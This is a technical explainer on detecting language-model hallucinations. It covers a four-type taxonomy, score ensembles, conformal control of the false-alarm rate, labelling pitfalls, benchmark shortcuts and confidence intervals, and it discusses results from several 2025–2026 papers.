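Chauhan sorts hallucinations by the kind of detector that could catch them. There are four types, whose initials spell DECK, based on whether the model repeats its wrong answer across samples and whether it gives that answer a high token probability. A "judge" here is a language model asked whether the answer is correct.

| Type | Samples | Token probabilities | Signals that can reveal it |
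|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Vary | High | Consistency, judge |
| Entrenched | Agree | High | Judge with independent training |
| Confabulation | Vary | Low | Consistency, token probabilities, judge |
| Knotted | Agree | Low | Token probabilities, judge |

Confabulation is a narrower category here than in Farquhar and colleagues' work, because it excludes varying answers that the model gives with high probability.

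Entrenched and knotted errors are both self-consistent, so no consistency score can pick them out, and neither can a combination of ten. To catch them, a black-box detector needs a signal that doesn't come from comparing the target model's samples, such as a judge's assessment or a second model's answers. The judge can also fail if it learned the same misconception from similar training data.

The taxonomy follows partly from its definitions, since a consistency score cannot flag an answer that it rates as consistent. The judges provide the useful evidence because they played no part in defining the four types. On PopQA, the consistency score and the judge disagreed on 29% of Llama-3-8B's hallucinations. In 72% of those disagreements, or about a fifth of all the hallucinations, the model had repeated its answer, so the consistency score accepted it and only the judge flagged the error.

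For GPT-4o on the same dataset, the consistency score caught hallucinations that the judge missed more often than the reverse. The two signals disagreed on 52% of hallucinations, and 70% of those disagreements were confabulations that only the consistency score flagged. So a judge does not make the consistency score redundant. However, frequent disagreement does not prove that two detectors complement each other, because a detector that flagged at random would also disagree often.

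Chauhan also checked whether questions about obscure people and things lead to confabulation, as they should if the model doesn't know the answer and has to guess. Confabulation was the most common type for all three models tested, at 50% for Llama-3-8B and 38% for both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But about 30% of the answers from GPT-4o and Gemini looked entrenched. The suggested reason is that PopQA uses fixed question templates. When asked for an obscure person's occupation, a model may confidently repeat a common answer such as "politician". This check included both correct and wrong answers, so it is weaker evidence about errors than the comparison with judges.

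### Combining scores without labels

The simplest ensemble averages the detectors' scores, which first have to be on the same scale. With ten samples, the eigenvalue score runs from about 1 to 10, semantic entropy from 0 to 2.30 and the share of disagreeing pairs from 0 to 1, so a plain average would mostly follow the eigenvalue score. One remedy is to replace each score with its rank among the same detector's scores for a batch of recent answers, which doesn't require knowing which answers were correct.

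A majority vote can combine scores that are on different scales, but it needs a threshold for each one. It also treats a score just above its threshold the same as one far above it. Other methods combine scores using weights fixed in advance. BSDetector takes a weighted average of a consistency score and the model's assessment of its own answer, according to *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026; "UQ" stands for uncertainty quantification).

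Averaging and majority voting can do badly when some of the scores are poor. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026) tried both methods on seven scores, some of which use token probabilities. Both had a mean AUROC of 87.2 over all the models and datasets, slightly below the 87.5 of the best single score. Nearly matching that score has some value, because a user with no labels would not know which score was best.

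But the average includes a bad failure on Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model, answering questions from CoQA, a dataset of conversations about a text. The model's long answers often differed a little in meaning, which disrupted the scores that sort samples into groups. Two versions of semantic entropy based on group sizes scored 33.6 and 36.6, well below chance, so they tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Averaging all the scores gave 47.1 and majority voting gave 67.9, while the eigenvalue score alone reached 81.9. Without labels, a builder has no direct way to notice that a score has reversed like this.

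### Learning the combination from labelled answers

With some labelled answers, a builder can give more weight to the scores that work. The tuned weighted average of Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) is the most restricted version:

combined score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Here s₁ to s_K are the K scores, and the weights w₁ to w_K lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A search program tries many sets of weights and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on the labelled answers. The search can reduce the weight of a useless score to zero, but it cannot use a score that ranks answers in the wrong order, because that would require a negative weight.

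Logistic regression allows negative weights, and its output is an estimated probability that the answer is a hallucination:

P(hallucination) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = b₀ + b₁s₁ + … + b_K s_K

As an invented example, let s₁ be the share of disagreeing pairs and s₂ be 1 minus the model's stated confidence, with z = −2 + 3s₁ + s₂. If 60% of pairs disagree and the stated confidence is 90%, z is −0.1 and the estimated probability is 48%. If no pairs disagree and the stated confidence is still 90%, z is −1.9 and the probability is 13%. Training finds the values of b₀ to b_K that best fit the labelled answers, usually with a penalty on large weights so that a few unusual answers don't have too much influence.

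In both methods, a rise in one score has the same effect on the total (z, in logistic regression) whatever the other scores are. Tree models don't have this restriction. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether disagreement is above 0.3 and then whether stated confidence is below 0.8, so it can learn that one score matters only when another is high. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, each trained on a random selection of the data. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, training each to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The flexibility of tree models also makes it easier to overfit, which means learning patterns that appear in the training data only by chance.

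### How well trained ensembles work

Chauhan and colleagues compared these four methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They drew ten samples per question and combined many kinds of scores, including consistency scores, token probabilities and the model's assessment of its own answer. The questions covered mathematics, factual knowledge, reading comprehension, Python programming and long answers about rivers and mushrooms. For the long answers, the detector judged each claim separately.

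They split each dataset at random 25 times, using 70% for training and 30% for testing, and averaged the results. With all the training data, the best ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 combinations of model and dataset. It was slightly lower in the other two, with 85.0 against 85.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on BigMath and 78.2 against 78.4 for GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA.

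The researchers chose the best single score by looking at the test results, which a builder cannot do in practice, and this put the ensembles at a disadvantage. But the ensembles also had some benefit of hindsight, because the figure of 30 counts whichever of the four ensemble methods did best in each case. The gains were often modest, and on programming questions they were between one and two points for every model. The largest gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro were on mathematics, where AUROC rose from 82.4 to 88.2 on BigMath and from 83.2 to 89.8 on OpenR1-Math.

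No ensemble method was best everywhere. On OpenR1-Math, the weighted average levelled off between 80 and 86, while random forest reached 90 for both Gemini models. On datasets where one score was already strong, logistic regression often matched or beat random forest. Chauhan and colleagues recommend logistic regression as the best compromise because it was competitive on every kind of task and needed fewer labels than the tree models.

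#### How many labels

On short answers, the weighted average often stopped improving after 100 to 200 labelled answers. Logistic regression usually needed 200 to 300, but on some datasets it kept improving up to 400 or 500. Tree models needed 300 to 500. Choosing the best single score also requires labelled answers, so training an ensemble on the same answers adds almost no labelling work.

These numbers could mislead a builder whose model is rarely wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 94% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, so 100 labelled answers would include only about six hallucinations, which is very few to learn from. GPT-4o mini answered only 8% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so the same number of labelled answers would include only about eight correct ones. Counting examples of the rarer class is safer than counting all labelled answers.

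More training data did not always help gradient boosting. On the long answers about rivers, increasing the training data from 20% to 70% of the dataset lowered its AUROC from 67.4 to 66.3 for GPT-4o mini and from 67.5 to 66.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The declines are small, and the researchers attribute them to overfitting. The method's extra complexity brought no benefit on these answers.

#### Probabilities and new datasets

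Trained ensembles also produced more accurate probabilities than single scores. If an ensemble gives 100 answers a 30% chance of being wrong, about 30 of them should be wrong. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between such estimates and the actual frequencies. The best ensemble had the smallest calibration error in 29 of the 32 cases, and it never exceeded six percentage points. Many single scores had large calibration errors even when they ranked answers well. This is unsurprising, because consistency scores measure disagreement and were not designed to be probabilities.

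An ensemble trained on one dataset also worked fairly well on a similar one. Chauhan and colleagues trained ensembles on one of two mathematics datasets and tested them on the other, and did the same for other pairs. The transferred ensembles beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases, tied in two and lost in three. Their AUROC was never more than three points below that of ensembles trained and tested on the same dataset. The researchers did not test transfer between subjects, such as from mathematics to factual questions, or from one target model to another.

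### What black-box ensembles gain and lose

The figure of 30 out of 32 includes ensembles that use token probabilities. For the five short-answer datasets, Chauhan and colleagues also trained ensembles on black-box scores alone. These ensembles beat the best single black-box score in 19 of 20 cases and tied in the other. The table shows the published AUROC figures, averaged over the five datasets.

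| Model | Best black-box score | Black-box ensemble | Best score of any kind | Full ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.0 | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.4 | 79.8 | 79.9 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4o | 76.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.1 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 78.5 |

Combining black-box scores added 2.8 points on average, and moving to the full ensemble added another 3.3. The paper calls black-box ensembles "nearly as effective as full ensembles", which seems generous because the second gain is larger than the first. But the black-box ensemble did about as well as the best single score of any kind, beating it in 10 of the 20 cases and tying once.

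The averages hide some large differences. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on OpenR1-Math, the black-box ensemble reached 78.5 and the full ensemble 90.2. Token probabilities from a single answer can't explain this gap, since the best score based on them was only 69.7, while the best individual score of any kind was 86.1. The 86.1 presumably came from a score that either asks the model to assess its own answer or combines token probabilities with sampling. One of these scores, the model's stated confidence, needs only text, so someone without access to token probabilities could try adding it to the black-box ensemble to narrow the gap.

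Small differences in these results deserve some caution, because the black-box figures and the figures for all detectors may not come from exactly the same calculation. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA, the published best score of any kind is 81.8 and the best black-box score is 82.8, though the first should never be lower than the second on the same data. The black-box ensemble also appears to beat the full ensemble there, by 85.7 to 82.2.

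The ceiling that Xue and colleagues found applies only to formulas that start from the same table of entailment probabilities, so the gain from black-box ensembles doesn't contradict it. These ensembles also compared the answers using exact matches, embeddings and BERTScore, which can correct some of the entailment model's mistakes.

Ensembles that combined only scores computed from the token probabilities of one answer did worse, beating their best member in 11 of 20 cases. Chauhan and colleagues think this is because the scores are too similar to one another. The panels of judge models described earlier had the same problem.

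### Setting a limit on false alarms

A trained ensemble ranks answers by how likely they seem to be hallucinations, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on how many correct answers it flags. Li and colleagues' method combines scores without learning weights and limits the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct answers flagged. It uses only correct answers for calibration.

Every additional score is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a detector combines five scores, each with a threshold that flags 10% of correct answers. If the scores are independent and the detector flags an answer whenever any score exceeds its threshold, it will flag 41% of correct answers (1 − 0.9⁵). The thresholds have to be stricter to bring this back to 10%.

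#### The procedure

1. The builder collects a calibration set of questions that the model answers correctly and computes all K scores for each. Li and colleagues used 1,000 questions by default.
2. For a new question, the detector computes the same K scores, with higher values meaning more suspicion.
3. It converts each score into a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of correct answers that look at least as suspicious:

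   p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) ÷ (1 + size of the calibration set)

4. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest.
5. It compares the j-th smallest p-value with the j-th threshold, where α is the highest acceptable false alarm rate:

   threshold j = (α ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)) × (j ÷ K)

6. It flags the answer if any p-value is at or below its threshold.

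The paper also divides the thresholds by 1 + ε, a small correction for the limited size of the calibration set. The example below leaves out this correction.

With five scores, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 is 2.283, and dividing the 10% target by it gives 0.1 ÷ 2.283, or 0.0438. Suppose 11 of the 1,000 answers in the calibration set score at least as high as the new answer on the first measure. The p-value is then 12/1,001, or 0.012. If the other four p-values are 0.015, 0.020, 0.3 and 0.5, the comparison goes as follows.

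| Step | p-value | Threshold | At or below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.0088 | No |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.0175 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.0263 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.0350 | No |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.0438 | No |

The detector raises a flag at the second step and doesn't need to check the rest.

Under this rule, a single score must provide strong evidence for the detector to flag an answer, but weaker evidence is enough when several scores agree. If the first p-value were 0.012 and the other four were all 0.5, the detector would not flag the answer. If all five were 0.04, it would, because 0.04 is below the last threshold. A simpler rule that gave each score an equal fifth of the 10% would flag an answer if any p-value were at most 0.02, so it would flag the first answer but not the second.

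The thresholds come from the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure. Dividing by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K keeps the false alarm rate within its limit even when the scores depend on one another, as consistency scores do, but it can make the detector stricter than necessary. If all five scores were copies of one score, the detector would flag an answer only when their shared p-value was at most 0.0438. The actual false alarm rate would be about 4.4%, well under the permitted 10%, and the detector would miss hallucinations that a looser rule could catch. Adding redundant or useless scores can therefore make the detector miss more hallucinations.

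#### What the guarantee covers

If the calibration set is large enough, the false alarm rate stays at or below α with high probability. It could still exceed α if an unlucky choice of calibration answers makes the thresholds too loose. The required size depends on the target rate, the number of scores and how certain the builder wants to be. The smallest possible p-value also sets a practical minimum. In the example, the calibration set needs at least 114 correct answers before a single score can meet the first threshold.

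The guarantee limits the false alarm rate but not the FDR among flagged answers. The two are easy to confuse because Benjamini and Yekutieli designed their procedure to control an FDR. Researchers usually use it when they test many hypotheses and want few of their positive findings to be false. Here, the procedure tests the K scores for one answer, and the hypothesis for each score is that it looks like one from a correct answer. If the answer is correct, every hypothesis is true and any rejection is a false discovery, so controlling the FDR among its scores controls the chance of flagging it.

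Even when the false alarm guarantee holds, the FDR still depends on the base rate of hallucinations. With a false alarm rate of 10% and a detection rate of 75%, the FDR is 24% if 300 of 1,000 answers are hallucinations and 76% if only 40 are.

The calibration answers must also resemble the correct answers the detector will see later. If users start asking harder questions, to which the model gives correct but more varied answers, the p-values for those answers will be too small and the false alarm rate can exceed the target. Li and colleagues calibrated on a mix of TriviaQA and CoQA and found that AUROC changed by less than 0.3 points. This is encouraging, but AUROC measures how well the detector ranks answers, so it doesn't show whether the false alarm rate stayed within the target.

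The method can also take more labelling than logistic regression. By the paper's labels, Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated on about 75% of TriviaQA questions, so finding 1,000 correct answers would mean checking about 4,000.

#### Results

The combined method had an average AUROC of 89.4 across all models and datasets, compared with 87.5 for the best single score, the eigenvalue score, and 87.2 for both averaging and majority voting. At a 10% false alarm rate, the combined method caught 72% to 77% of hallucinations on HaluEval, a set of questions for testing hallucination, while the best single score for each model caught 69% to 72%. Simple averaging was almost as good as the combined method for two of the four models on HaluEval.

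These figures look much higher than the results from OpenHalDet, partly because of how Li and colleagues define a hallucination. They label questions, not individual answers. In most experiments, a question counts as correct only if at least 18 of its 20 samples match the reference answer. If a model gives the right answer 15 times and five different wrong ones, the question counts as a hallucination even if the user received the right answer. The labels therefore depend partly on how much the samples disagree, which makes the task easier for scores that measure disagreement.

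The table shows some of the cases in which a single score beat the combined method. "Judge labels" means that a language model, instead of a word-overlap rule, decided whether each sample matched the reference.

| Case | Combined method | Best single score | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 62.2 | 75.6 (lexical similarity) | 64.7 |
| GSM8K mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B | 74.1 | 83.8 (lexical similarity) | 71.9 |
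| CoQA, Qwen3-4B | 76.1 | 81.9 (eigenvalue) | 47.1 |
| CoQA with judge labels, Llama-3.1-8B | 91.1 | 93.2 (eigenvalue) | 88.2 |
| TriviaQA with judge labels, Llama-3.1-8B | 95.5 | 95.8 (eigenvalue) | 95.0 |

With judge labels, the eigenvalue score beat the combined method for all four models, by about two points on CoQA and at most 0.3 on TriviaQA.

Much of the combined method's average lead over the eigenvalue score comes from mathematics questions. On GSM8K, the eigenvalue score fell to 49.5 for one model and 43.6 for the other, 13 and 31 points below the combined method. The main benefit of combining detectors here is a lower risk of relying on a score that fails on a new kind of question. A builder with labelled answers from the actual task can check for such a failure directly, and may then prefer the best single score or a trained ensemble.

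### When every signal is weak

Combining scores helps little when none of them works on its own. Chauhan tested this with 500 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset, counting a response as correct if it expressed uncertainty or declined to answer. GPT-4o made up an answer to 91% of them. Of the 15 scores computed for it, 13 fell below 50, and the best reached only 52.8. All the ensembles scored between 41 and 61 across the three models, so none was a usable detector. But for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, where the individual scores were strong, a weighted average of the top three reached 93.9, compared with 88.8 for the best judge alone.

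A detector that scores far below 50 still carries information, because reversing its output would raise the score above 50. GPT-4o's P(True) score on SelfAware would go from 33.1 to 66.9. Logistic regression could learn this reversal from labelled unanswerable questions, but the same negative weight would hurt detection on TriviaQA, where P(True) scored 67.5 without reversal, so the ensemble would first have to identify the type of question.

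Hallucinations can be just as difficult to detect in answers based on documents. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detectors on RAGTruth, where models write answers from retrieved texts and human experts mark the unsupported content. Every detector scored between 43 and 57, and none was significantly better than chance. Most of them use the model's internal states, so the results are only indirect evidence about text-only ensembles, but the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT, which works from text, was also close to chance.

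Averaging weak signals like these helps more when their errors are independent. If five scores each had an AUROC of 55 and followed bell curves, their average would reach about 61 with independent errors, but only 55.5 if the scores had a correlation of 0.8. Independent scores that are at chance would add nothing.

Chauhan recommends routing unanswerable questions to a refusal or a document search before any scoring. This moves the problem to an earlier step, since the system must first reliably recognise such questions.

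## Labelling a test set without misleading yourself

To measure a detector, a builder runs it on answers already labeled correct or incorrect. The detection rate, the false alarm rate, AUROC and every curve in the next two sections depend on those labels. A poor detector can look good if the labels are wrong or if the test set contains clues to them.

### Four ways to label an answer

Alias matching checks an answer against a list of accepted forms, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. It takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and works best on names and numbers, but no list is complete. If the list for a sports question contains only "soccer", the correct answer "football" counts as wrong. Accepting any answer that contains an alias causes the opposite mistake, because "Ennio Morricone or James Horner" counts as right even if only one of them is.

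Word overlap is a less strict test. The usual measure is Rouge-L, applied here to the answer and the reference rather than to two samples. If their longest common word sequence contains c words, the answer n words and the reference r words, the score is 2c ÷ (n + r). Li and colleagues, whose method for combining scores appeared in the previous section, counted an answer as wrong if it scored 0.3 or less. These invented examples show how that rule can fail.

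| Reference | Answer | Rouge-L | Label | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ennio Morricone | It was Ennio Morricone | 0.67 | Correct | Correct |
| Ennio Morricone | The music for The Mission was written by the composer Ennio Morricone | 0.29 | Wrong | Correct |
| 1 October 1998 | 1 October 1989 | 0.67 | Correct | Wrong |

A judge model can recognise that the long sentence is correct and the date is not. It needs to see the reference answer, since otherwise it is just another detector. Li and colleagues also tried this method, asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rate each answer's consistency with the reference from 0 to 100 and accepting ratings above 80. A judge can still accept an answer that is close but wrong, or reject a correct one that is worded differently from the reference, and the cut-off of 80 is arbitrary. The researchers expect more capable judges to give better labels.

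Human review is the slowest method, and people overlook errors and disagree about half-right answers. It is often most useful for auditing a faster method. Two people could label 200 answers without seeing the automatic label or the detector's score, settle their disagreements, and count how often the automatic label was wrong.

That count shows roughly how much damage the labels do. Suppose a share a of the answers labelled as hallucinations are really correct, and a share b of those labelled correct are really hallucinations. If these mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's score, then:

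measured AUROC − 50 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 50)

If 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 85 would score only 78. Random labelling mistakes shrink the differences between detectors but don't change their ranking.

The labelling method can also change the base rate of hallucination. For Llama-3.1-8B on CoQA, Li and colleagues counted 63% of questions as hallucinated with Rouge-L and 84% with the judge, so at least a fifth of the questions changed label. On GSM8K mathematics questions, the judge instead lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-Math, from 78% with Rouge-L to 66%.

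### How new labels changed the ranking

Labelling errors are often not random. The table gives AUROC for five of Li and colleagues' scores on Llama-3.1-8B, first with Rouge-L labels and then with the judge's. Kernel semantic entropy is related to KLE.

| Score | CoQA: Rouge-L / judge | TriviaQA: Rouge-L / judge |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity | 87.9 / 73.6 | 88.7 / 80.2 |
| Eigenvalue score | 89.8 / 93.2 | 94.3 / 95.8 |
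| Kernel semantic entropy | 87.8 / 90.6 | 92.3 / 93.4 |
| Semantic entropy from group sizes | 85.2 / 85.8 | 92.0 / 92.7 |
| Semantic entropy with token probabilities | 65.3 / 64.1 | 84.7 / 85.7 |

When judge labels replaced Rouge-L labels, lexical similarity fell from third to sixth of the seven scores on CoQA. Most of the entropy-based scores rose a little, though semantic entropy with token probabilities fell slightly for two of the four models. Lexical similarity changed more on HaluEval at a fixed false alarm rate of 10%, where the share of hallucinations it caught fell from 65% to 22% for Llama-2-13B and from 41% to zero for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

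Lexical similarity is the average Rouge-L overlap between samples, so it has the same weaknesses as the Rouge-L label. Suppose a model answers a question correctly every time, but in long sentences with different wording. The sentences overlap little with the two-word reference, so they are labelled as hallucinations. They also overlap little with one another, so the detector flags them. The evaluation then counts a correct answer as a detected hallucination. In this case the labelling mistake and the detector's mistake have the same cause, so the formula for random mistakes no longer applies.

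Judge labels could favour some scores too. The eigenvalue score and a judge both compare meanings with a neural network, so part of the score's gain may come from shared biases rather than better labels. Li and colleagues did not compare either set of labels with human ones, so we can't tell from their results. A builder can reduce the risk by labelling with a method that the detector doesn't use. If the detector includes a judge, the labels need to come from a different judge or from people.

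### Labelling one answer or a whole question

A test set can label each answer as true or false, which shows whether the text a user received was false. It can instead label each question by the share of its sampled answers that are wrong. This shows whether the model is prone to error on that question, which could help a system decide which questions to send to a search engine. Question labels favour consistency scores, by an amount that depends on the share of wrong answers used as the cut-off.

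Li and colleagues usually label a question "correct" if at most two of its 20 samples are wrong, which limits how much the samples can disagree. If 18 samples are right and agree in meaning, at least 153 of the 190 possible pairs agree, so at most 19% disagree. Any question with more disagreement must therefore be labelled a hallucination, and a perfect comparison of meanings would identify all such questions without error. Allowing six wrong samples raises the limit to 52%. When the label describes a single answer, there is almost no limit, because the user may have received the one correct answer among 20 different ones.

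The HaluEval results follow this pattern. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B at three cut-offs.

| Score | At most 2 of 20 wrong | At most 4 wrong | At most 6 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue score | 90.8 | 85.9 | 81.7 |
| Lexical similarity | 90.5 | 89.2 | 87.7 |
| Kernel semantic entropy | 90.1 | 89.3 | 88.8 |
| Semantic entropy from group sizes | 82.8 | 78.8 | 77.0 |

The eigenvalue score is the best single score at the strictest cut-off but only fourth of seven at the loosest. By contrast, changing the Rouge-L threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 or 0.4 made no real difference, according to the paper. Darshan and colleagues' rule, which required all three samples to miss, was far looser. Readers comparing AUROC figures from two papers should therefore check what a label means in each before looking at the detectors.

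### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Some benchmarks supply ready-made right and wrong answers instead of collecting the target model's own answers. A detector can then succeed by using differences in style between the two kinds of answer. If the wrong answers were all full sentences and the right ones all single names, a detector could separate them by counting words.

In PARALLAX, Hussain and Kantarcioglu found this kind of problem in four of the six datasets they examined. All four put the answer text in the prompt. To measure how much the wording alone revealed, the researchers compared the words of the hallucinated and reference answers. This comparison reached an AUROC of 98 on HaluEval, 89 on a set of legal questions, 71 on the medical set MedHallu and 69 on TruthfulQA. Because it needs the reference answer, it can check a dataset but can't be used as a detector. More direct evidence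 comes from DRIFT, their own white-box detector, which scored 96 on HaluEval with the ready-made answers and 62 when they ran it again with answers the model wrote itself.

The entailment version of SelfCheckGPT did not benefit from the shortcut, scoring 43 on HaluEval. It averaged 54 on TruthfulQA and 56 on HaluBench across 12 models, both near chance. Ready-made answers are a poor test of consistency because the target model didn't write them. Scores that ignore the main answer, such as semantic entropy, are identical for both answers when a dataset pairs each question with one right and one wrong answer. Their AUROC is then exactly 50, however well they work on the model's own answers.

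PARALLAX is a preprint, and some of its numbers conflict. It states that no method exceeded 57 on RAGTruth, but its results table lists 78 for one white-box method. The wording check scores 77 on HaluBench in that table but about 50 in a diagram. This discrepancy matters because PARALLAX treats HaluBench as free of the shortcut. The drop from 96 to 62 doesn't depend on any of these conflicting numbers.

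You can't tell from a dataset's name whether a study has this problem. Li and colleagues used HaluEval's questions but sampled their own answers, so the shortcut in the supplied answers could not affect their results. A builder can test any labelled set by training a simple classifier on the answer text alone. If it predicts the labels well, they can be inferred from the wording.

### Sanity checks for long reasoning

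A detector for long answers can also score well for the wrong reason. Several recent methods are presented as judging a model's reasoning, but they may only be comparing the final answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests for this problem. FORCE replaces the final answer in every sample with the correct one, in a standard format, and leaves the reasoning unchanged. REMOVE deletes the steps that announce the answer. Each response keeps its original label, so a detector that uses the reasoning should still separate good responses from bad ones.

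The researchers ran eight black-box scores on five models and four reasoning benchmarks, with ten samples per question. The table gives AUROC for GPT-OSS-120B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| Score | FORCE | REMOVE |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| Semantic entropy | 50.0 | 77.4 |
| Non-contradiction | 65.1 | 65.5 |
| RACE | 56.9 | 63.8 |
| TRACT | 69.4 | 69.7 |

RACE, which compares reasoning as well as answers, was unstable in other settings too. It scored 24 with FORCE and 59 with REMOVE for Gemma-3-27B on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

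TRACT is Zollicoffer and colleagues' own detector. It uses simple features of the text, such as whether hedging words become more common as the reasoning goes on, how much step lengths vary, and whether different samples end with similar vocabulary. It is stable partly by design, because it first discards the steps that announce the answer. It also scored below chance for one model, Nova Pro, with 44.6 on a task about tracking swapped objects.

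A detector that only claims to compare answers isn't defective if it fails FORCE, because a method such as exact match has to score 50 when every answer is identical. The tests matter when someone claims that a detector evaluates reasoning. The researchers say that passing them is necessary but doesn't prove that the detector checks each step. All of their tasks have a single correct answer, so the tests would need adapting for biographies or summaries.

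### One protocol for many detectors

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because their labels, prompts and datasets differ. The OpenHalDet benchmark (Li et al., a different group) holds these constant. For each question, it stores one main answer from the target model and five extra samples, and every detector uses the same stored material. GPT-4o-mini, given the reference answers, labels each answer as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. The benchmark covers 17 datasets, including ordinary question answering, code, tool use and multilingual questions.

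On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, more access to the model again mattered mainly among the best detectors, where the top white-box detector scored 82.0 and the top black-box one 73.7. No black-box score was reliable across all tasks and models. The highest black-box result was 82.4, from lexical similarity on mathematics with Qwen3-14B, almost level with the best detector of any kind on that task. Lexical similarity scored only 51.9 on summarisation with the same model. The BERTScore version of SelfCheckGPT reached 73.8 on multilingual questions with Llama-3.1-8B but only 52.7 with Qwen3-14B. Using the model's stated confidence to detect hallucinations gave results from 50.3 to 69.4.

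These figures may be slightly too high. No result in OpenHalDet's main table falls below 50, although dozens lie between 50 and 55. A useless score should land below 50 about as often as above it, so the researchers may have reversed scores that ranked answers backwards on a dataset. Someone building a detector can do this only with labelled answers from the same task. The benchmark also uses only one judge and one random seed, so small gaps between detectors are weak evidence that one is better.

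### Why labelled errors matter

Correct examples are often easier to collect than errors because reference books are full of true statements. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that, in an idealised setting, a detector trained only on correct examples usually cannot succeed.

The detector is given a list of possible worlds, each of which determines which statements are true, but is not told which world is real. It receives true statements one at a time and will eventually receive every one of them. At each step, it can also check whether the model produces particular statements. It must eventually settle on the right answer to whether the model ever produces a false statement. By the theorem, this is possible exactly when a learner could eventually identify the real world from the true statements alone,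 which was already known to be impossible for most collections of worlds.

For example, suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world 5, only the first five are true. There is a similar world for every other number, and one more in which every statement is true. The model produces all the statements. The detector is given examples of true statements, at first only statements 1 to 5, repeated. If this is world 5, the model hallucinates, so the detector must eventually flag it. When it does, statement 6 appears among the examples, which rules out world 5, and the process repeats with six statements. If this continues forever, every statement is true, yet the detector keeps wrongly flagging the model. A detector that never flags the model is wrong in world 5.

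The paper gives an example in which each world's true statements are the multiples of some number, and it claims that detection is impossible there. This appears to be a mistake, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually identifies the world. The theorem doesn't depend on this example.

The difficulty disappears if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false. In world 5, it will eventually receive statement 6 with that label. It can then check whether the model produces statement 6, and if so, the model hallucinates. Karbasi and colleagues show that detection is then possible for every such list of worlds.

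The theorem concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, with unlimited time and no prompts. A practical detector only has to rank a finite set of answers better than chance, so the theorem does not rule out useful consistency scores. But a similar asymmetry appears in practice. A builder can set a limit on false alarms using only correct answers, as Li and colleagues did when combining scores, but needs labelled hallucinations to measure how many the detector catches at that limit.

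### Splits, intervals and enough errors

A builder uses labelled answers to choose a score, a comparison method, weights and a threshold. The final measurement needs different labelled answers, because the best of many options tends to look better than it is on the data used to choose it. If 20 useless detectors each have a measured AUROC that typically strays four points from 50, the best of them will score about 57 on average. OpenHalDet uses 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, with the same share of hallucinations in each part. All answers to the same question should go in the same part, because otherwise a detector can score well on the test by remembering questions from training.

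Every measured rate also needs a confidence interval, which shows how much it could change with a different set of test questions. An easy way to get one is the bootstrap. The builder draws answers at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, then computes the AUROC on it. The builder repeats this 1,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In PARALLAX, the best detector on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 75.1, with a bootstrap interval of 72.7 to 77.3, and DRIFT had an AUROC of 72.9, with an interval of 70.3 to 75.3. To compare two detectors on the same answers, it is better to compute the difference between their AUROCs in each bootstrap set and check whether the interval for that difference includes zero.

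The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of answers in the rarer class. The table uses a standard approximation for a detector with a true AUROC of 75, tested on 1,000 answers.

| Hallucinations among 1,000 answers | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | 75 ± 12 |
| 50 | 75 ± 8 |
| 100 | 75 ± 6 |
| 300 | 75 ± 4 |

If a test set has only 50 hallucinations, collecting ten times as many correct answers would barely narrow the interval. The detection rate is even less certain. If a detector catches 35 of the 50, its measured rate is 70%, give or take 13 points.

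Each target model needs its own set of labelled errors, because models get different questions wrong. If a model is wrong 6% of the time, finding 300 hallucinations means labelling about 5,000 answers. Harder questions would produce hallucinations faster, but the detector may behave differently on them, and the base rate will no longer match the rate in actual use.

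## Drawing and reading the ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how a detector performs at every possible threshold. The vertical axis is the detection rate, the share of hallucinations the detector catches. The horizontal axis is the false alarm rate, the share of correct answers it wrongly flags. Drawing the curve requires only a set of labelled answers and the detector's score for each.

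### From counts to a curve

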